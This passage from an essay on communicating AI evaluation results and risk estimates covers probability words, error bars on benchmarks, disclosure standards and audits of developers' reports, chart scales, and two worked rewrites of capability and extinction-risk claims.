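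A fixed baseline shows how far the danger has grown, but a current baseline is needed to show how much of that growth a single release would cause. Suppose a freely downloadable model already makes success 2.4 times as likely as the 2023 tools did, and a new model would raise that to 2.5. Withholding the new model would prevent very little, since people could use the old one. A government deciding whether to strengthen its defences against epidemics needs the comparison with 2023. A company deciding whether to release a model needs both comparisons, because a series of releases can be dangerous even if each adds little.

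Old baselines are also hard to recreate. Hong and colleagues had to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search results to keep their control group free of AI, and 4 of its 76 members still reported using an AI tool at least once. In Anthropic's trial, the control group had only basic internet resources, although ChatGPT was already available in 2023. A control group with 2023 chatbots might have scored above 25%, which would have lowered Opus 4's ratio.

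## Reporting norms and the evidence that they work

Intelligence agencies, climate scientists, doctors and AI evaluators have proposed rules for reporting numbers. Some rules fix what a word or unit means. Others require an extra figure, such as the control group's result or a margin of error. Researchers have run tests with readers on several rules for reporting probabilities and medical risks. For AI evaluations, they have mostly measured whether developers follow the rules, which doesn't show whether the rules help readers understand the results.

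### Fixed meanings for probability words

"Likely" can mean anything from just over 50% to almost certain. To reduce this ambiguity, US intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) each publish a table that assigns a range of probabilities to each term for likelihood. The American table is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for intelligence analysis. The two tables assign different ranges to some of the same terms.

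| Probability | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | no term (the table starts at 1%) | exceptionally unlikely (0–1%) |
| 25% | unlikely (20–45%) | unlikely (0–33%) |
| 60% | likely (55–80%) | about as likely as not (33–66%) |
| 85% | very likely (80–95%) | likely (66–100%) |

Publishing a table that defines probability words doesn't ensure that readers use it. Budescu and colleagues found that people read the IPCC's probability words as less extreme than intended, taking "very likely", for example, to mean something closer to an even chance. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the word in the sentence. Putting the range there is the best-tested norm for probability words, and it adds only a few characters.

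Forecasters have a reason to resist giving numbers, because vague words help them stay credible after a mistake. *Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025) reviews studies which found that speakers prefer to express uncertainty in words, while listeners prefer to receive numbers.

Bodenberger and Thommes also tested whether the choice affects decisions. They gave 200 people in the UK five lottery tickets, one at a time, each of which could win 200 pence. Of these people, 51 saw the chance of winning as a percentage and 149 saw it as one of the IPCC's phrases. Participants named the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket. A computer then made a random offer and bought the ticket if the offer was higher, so participants did best by naming the ticket's true worth. Afterwards, the 149 people who had seen phrases translated them into percentages.

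| Phrase (percentage shown to the other group) | Median translation | Range of translations | Average price, percentage | Average price, phrase | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely (1%) | 5% | 0–95% | 75p | 76p | 2p |
| Unlikely (25%) | 25% | 0–80% | 98p | 89p | 50p |
| About as likely as not (50%) | 50% | 2–100% | 120p | 109p | 100p |
| Likely (75%) | 70% | 25–100% | 154p | 140p | 150p |
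| Virtually certain (99%) | 95% | 20–100% | 173p | 163p | 198p |

The typical translation was close to the intended one, but individual translations varied greatly. People who saw phrases also asked for less money than people who saw percentages when the chance of winning was medium or high. In the raw data, these differences fell short of the usual significance threshold (p-values from 0.075 to 0.092). Bodenberger and Thommes then compared the percentage group only with people who had translated the phrase roughly as intended, adjusting for age, gender and other differences. The phrase lowered the asking price by 14 pence for "about as likely as not" and by 23 pence for "likely", both statistically significant.

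They conclude that words affect decisions even when readers understand them correctly, because readers can't be sure they have understood. That is plausible, but people who translate a phrase correctly may differ from others in ways the adjustment missed. The result also doesn't show that numbers always improve decisions, since for "about as likely as not", the phrase group's average price was closer to the average winnings than the number group's was.

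The first row matters most for reports of catastrophic risk. People who read that they had a 1% chance of winning 200 pence asked for an average of 75 pence for their ticket, more than 37 times its expected value. The design may have contributed, because participants drew from an urn of ten tickets, and no fixed number of winning tickets among ten gives a 1% chance. Still, a precise number evidently doesn't guarantee that readers will treat a small probability as small.

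Another drawback of fixed tables is that converting a forecast into a word discards information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into categories like those in the American table. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

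The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen, a forecast of p has an average error of p(1 − p). Rounding p to the midpoint m of a range adds (p − m)². A forecast of 78% falls in the American range for "likely", whose midpoint is 67.5%, so rounding it raises the average error from 0.172 to 0.183, or by about 6%.

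For extinction risk, rounding forecasts to verbal categories can hide almost all of the disagreement. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the public's later median of 1 in 30 million are both "exceptionally unlikely" in the IPCC's table, although the first is more than 100,000 times the second. Printing the category's numerical range beside the term would not show this difference, so readers need the forecasts themselves.

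### Absolute risks, common denominators and time windows

Doctors have similar norms for describing risks to patients. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards, a checklist for leaflets and websites that help patients choose between treatments, include several rules for presenting probabilities. The writer should specify the group of patients and the period, use the same denominator and period for every option, and show both the positive and the negative frame. For the drug that prevents hip fractures, the writer would say that within three years, 10 in 100 people break a hip without the drug and 90 do not, while 5 in 100 break a hip with the drug and 95 do not.

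Good evidence shows that decision aids work as a whole. In the 2024 Cochrane review of trials, by Stacey and colleagues, people who used them were about twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks as people who received usual care. But decision aids also explain the illness and the treatments, and people who receive usual care may never see a probability. The trials therefore support giving patients well-presented figures, but they don't show how much each formatting rule contributes.

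The evidence for reporting absolute figures comes from the experiments on relative risk, in which relative reductions persuaded people more but did not clearly improve their understanding. The case for a common denominator rests on results such as Yamagishi's. If both death rates in that study had been given out of 10,000, people would have compared 1,286 with 2,414, and few would have got the order wrong.

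A common denominator is awkward when risks differ by many orders of magnitude. The public's two median estimates of extinction risk, 5% and 1 in 15 million, become 750,000 in 15 million and 1 in 15 million. This makes the size of the gap obvious but replaces the familiar 5% with an unfamiliar fraction. A writer could instead keep the percentage and add that the first estimate is 750,000 times the second.

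These norms assume the writer wants readers to understand a risk, which isn't the same as wanting them to act on it. *Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) advises communicators to inform people rather than persuade them, present evidence in a balanced way, admit uncertainty, say how good the evidence is and anticipate misinformation.

By Blastland and colleagues' standard, a format for presenting a drug's benefit succeeds only if readers can afterwards say how large the benefit is. Someone running a campaign would count a relative figure as a success if it made more patients take the drug, but that alone would not meet the standard. The same standard applies to a chart that makes people more or less worried about AI.

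In experiments published in 2020, van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range for figures such as unemployment and migration lowered readers' trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. Those were official statistics, and readers may react differently to a company's figures about its own product. But the results give AI developers little reason to leave out error bars for fear of losing readers' trust.

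### Error bars on AI evaluations

Developers often highlight the highest score in a table without checking whether the difference could be due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes that they report the number of questions and the standard error of each score. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary if the test had used different questions of the same kind. For questions marked right or wrong, it is

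standard error = √(s(1 − s) ÷ n),

where s is the score and n is the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

Suppose that a model scores 90% on a 200-question test and its successor scores 95%. The standard errors are 2.1 and 1.5 percentage points. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or 2.6 points. The measured improvement is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 10.1, so there may be no real improvement. With 1,000 questions and the same scores, the interval would shrink to between 2.7 and 7.3.

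Miller's most useful recommendation for comparing models is to compare their results question by question. Both models answered the same 200 questions, so luck in the choice of questions partly cancels out. If the newer model got every question right that the older one did, plus ten more, the interval for the improvement would be 2.0 to 8.0 percentage points, and the improvement would be clear. A reader who sees only the scores of 90% and 95% can't calculate this interval, so the developer has to report it.

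A benchmark score is less certain when the questions come in groups. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong, so its answers about that passage aren't separate pieces of evidence. When Miller allowed for this with real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34.

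Repeating the same questions also reduces the standard error only up to a point. In an example where question difficulty varies evenly from trivial to impossible, Miller calculates that six attempts per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by five-ninths. No number of attempts could reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

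The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *New Report* that common ways of reporting benchmarks can confuse different meanings of performance and misstate uncertainty. In the publication that *New Report* introduces, NIST proposes a statistical model that also estimates each question's difficulty. NIST tried this method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks and found that it estimated uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods.

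These tests evaluate the statistics and don't show how readers use error bars. Error bars also account for only some of the ways a score can mislead. For example, a narrow interval around GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 would exclude the 99.9% it scored with another harness.

### Standards for disclosure

A reader can judge the effects of a harness or scoring rule only if the developer discloses it. Several governments have published guidance on disclosure. The practices in NIST's draft guidance are voluntary and cover three stages, from choosing benchmarks to reporting results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. Canada's innovation department, ISED, set out principles meant for developers, governments and independent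 researchers in *What information should AI evaluators share?*

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, gives the most direct advice on comparisons. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how a model produces its answers from how an evaluator scores them. It recommends always scoring every model the same way. Prompts and settings should also be the same if the aim is to compare models under equal conditions, but they may differ if the aim is to find out the most that each model can do. It also recommends statistically robust baselines, such as human scores, so that readers can tell whether 10% is a good result. Interpreting results is outside its scope, so it offers little guidance on how to describe a 5-point gain.

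In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a more detailed standard for benchmarks of knowledge that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts, some of them from AI companies, to develop it. Its 28 criteria cover the whole evaluation. For example, a developer should state the confidence interval and the number of runs, give an example question, and say what result would prove its conclusion wrong. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement.

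Five of the criteria concern the comparison group. A developer that compares a model with people should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, and how the human test differed from the AI test. If it has no human baseline, it should explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues refer readers to a 2025 guide to human baselines by K. L. Wei and colleagues. Citing that team's work, they complain that developers sometimes describe a model as "above human average" without saying which humans they mean, and they advise calculating in advance how many people a baseline needs.

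STREAM covers only how an evaluation is reported, so a badly designed evaluation can meet every criterion if the developer describes it fully. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to decide whether a model is safe.

### How well developers comply

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored three companies' reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Two of the researchers usually scored each evaluation separately, and all three settled disagreements. They also let the companies respond. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so an outside team might have judged some criteria differently.

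At most 23 criteria can apply to one evaluation because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. Developers at least partly met 16 of the 23 somewhere in the three reports, but each individual evaluation met far fewer. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The best evaluation for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of 23, and the best for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. No report gave an example question, fully described how testers prompted the model, or specified what would disprove its conclusions.

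Readers need to know which version of a test a developer used. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which suggests no progress. OpenAI used a version where the model picks one correct answer. When the test's designers ran the harder version they recommend, where the model must find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI couldn't have mentioned this difference, because the designers published the recommended version only after OpenAI's report.

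Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so a reader could have taken its chart as showing routine progress between product versions. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On the virology test, however, the experts had taken a harder version than the model did, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

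All three reports came out before STREAM, so the scores can't show whether the standard has changed anything. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026), a much larger audit, suggests that documentation is still poor. It collected about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the audit looked for.

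On 180 pairs of models and benchmarks that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outside evaluators supplied an average of 16.6%. Part of the data came from leaderboards, so the database may be missing some settings that were in the original documents. The audit measures what readers can find in the public record, which may be less than what developers have written.

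Reuel and colleagues also checked whether different organisations got the same scores. Only 1.8% of model and benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, and the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold in 7.2% of those pairs. Among the 181 groups of results where several organisations had used the same metric, the share was 51.9%. Depending on the denominator, the audit could be cited as evidence that evaluators rarely disagree or that they disagree about half the time. The threshold also doesn't account for chance, so some of the disagreements on small tests may be noise.

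Their remedy is a website that lists missing information automatically. Researchers can see the settings, while policymakers see a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The people they interviewed liked the site, and one said it saved a lot of time, but this is weak evidence that the interviewees understood it. A systematic study of how well people can use the site is planned.

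### Linear, log or both

Romano and colleagues concluded from their COVID-19 experiment that the media should use a linear axis, or at least show both linear and logarithmic axes. Their comprehension results support using a linear axis by default in graphs of deaths.

The case for using a log scale by default is strongest when a chart is mainly meant to show the growth rate. On a linear chart tall enough for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon, a one-hour horizon would reach 8% of the height. Most earlier models would sit so close to the bottom that a reader couldn't tell whether growth among them had been fast or slow.

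For METR's chart, a log axis is therefore the better default for showing the trend, and a linear axis for comparing the hours of work that two recent models can handle. On the log version, gridlines at 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, each marked "2×", make it harder to mistake equal steps for equal numbers of hours. A label at the midpoint between two gridlines would address the mistake the students in Vilnius made.

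These precautions are sensible, but there is little direct evidence that they work. Explaining log axes helped some readers, but the experiments covered earlier compared log axes with linear ones, so they can't show whether presenting both charts works better than presenting either alone. Two charts also take up twice the space, so an editor with room for only one will still have to choose.

### More formats, more work

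A report that followed every norm would need a paragraph of figures for each claim. It would give each score with an uncertainty interval, the number of questions, the harness, an earlier model's score and a human baseline, and each risk as a percentage, as 1 in X and in both frames. Policymakers told Reuel and colleagues that they have little time to work through such details. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the burden on developers with a three-page template, but readers still have to work through the completed template.

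Adding a format can be worthwhile when it gives readers the figure their decision requires, as gallons per 100 miles did in Larrick and Soll's experiment. This is a better reason to include a format than completeness, so restatements that don't help with any decision the reader faces can probably be left out.

A deeper objection is that no format is neutral. Bodenberger and Thommes describe research on directionality, the way a phrase draws attention either to an event happening or to its not happening. "Unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, while even a low percentage tends to draw attention to it happening. "A 5% chance of extinction" and "extinction is very unlikely" could therefore leave different impressions on two readers who have the same number in mind. Giving both frames may balance the emphasis, but the writer still has to choose which to put first.

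Reporting norms can still help even if they aren't neutral. If every developer reports the same figures in the same order, the choice of format no longer depends on how good the results are. The format then reveals less about the developer's opinion, and readers can compare reports more easily. These are reasons to report consistently even if nobody can agree on the ideal format.

The hardest problem is that the norms apply only to the original author. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, has said that people drop the caveats when they describe its chart. In a note published by METR (2026), he wrote that many people overstate the precision of time horizons and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. Thompson proposes as a general rule that a measure that becomes a meme grows more popular but less precise.

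METR had published its confidence intervals all along, so publishing them isn't enough. One response is to build the most important qualification into the claim itself, as in "the model completes five-hour software tasks half the time". A footnote about the success rate is lost when someone copies only the headline, whereas a journalist would have to cut "half the time" deliberately. Nobody seems to have tested whether people are more likely to keep the qualification when they repeat a claim worded this way.

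### A capability claim rewritten

The following claim is invented, but it combines real figures with common misreadings:

> AI's abilities have doubled in under four months, and Claude Opus 4.5 can now work on its own for nearly five hours.

It compares Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with GPT-5, released that August. Using METR's figures from January 2026, before it revised its tasks, a version that follows the norms would be:

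METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing software and research tasks that take skilled people about 5 hours (95% confidence interval: about 2 to 20 hours), and an 80% chance of completing tasks that take them about half an hour. The length of tasks that leading models have a 50% chance of completing has doubled roughly every six to seven months since 2019.

| Original | Rewritten | Reason for the change |
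|---|---|---|
| "abilities have doubled" | the length of tasks has doubled | Task length has a true zero; capability has no agreed ratio scale. |
| "in under four months" | "every six to seven months since 2019" | The growth from one model to the next depends too much on METR's choice of tasks. |
| "work on its own for" | "tasks that take skilled people" | METR measures human working time, not the model's. |
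| no type of task | "software and research tasks" | Kwa puts another Claude model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes. |
| no success rate | "an even chance" and "an 80% chance" | An employer who can't check the work needs the higher rate. |
| "nearly five hours" | "about 5 hours", with an interval | The estimate is too uncertain for the difference between "nearly" and "about" to matter. |

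The choice of trend follows Kwa, who considers the long-run slope one of the paper's most important results, more important than the exact horizon of any particular model. A writer describing the current pace could use a shorter window instead, but would have to state which one.

The new version is about three times as long. If there is room for only one sentence, "Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take people about five hours" keeps the type of task, the human baseline and the success rate. It omits the interval, and "about five hours" does not convey a range from 2 to 20 hours.

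### A risk claim rewritten

This headline, also invented, uses a real average from AI Impacts' 2023 survey:

> AI experts put the risk of human extinction at 16%.

A version that follows the norms would be:

In a 2023 survey, 655 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5 in 100 and the mean was 14 in 100. Other researchers, asked about humans losing control of AI with no time limit, gave a median answer of 10 in 100.

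The 16% came from a question without a time limit, so the rewritten claim uses the version about the next 100 years. Different researchers answered that version and their mean was 14.4%, so this is a separate result, not a restatement of the first. The longer description of the outcome is necessary because the question also covers humanity surviving but losing control of its future.

The claim gives both the median and the mean because they differ so much. All the figures use the same denominator, so readers can compare them easily. "AI researchers" replaces "AI experts" because being good at AI research doesn't make someone good at forecasting AI's effects.

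The last sentence reports a second answer from the same survey to warn readers that the estimate is uncertain, as an error bar does in the capability claim. A confidence interval would show how much the median might change with a different sample of researchers, but the wording of the question could matter more. An interval around 5% would probably be narrow and would make the estimate look more reliable than it is.

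The rewritten claim doesn't convert the risk into a yearly rate, because the researchers didn't say that the risk was the same every year.
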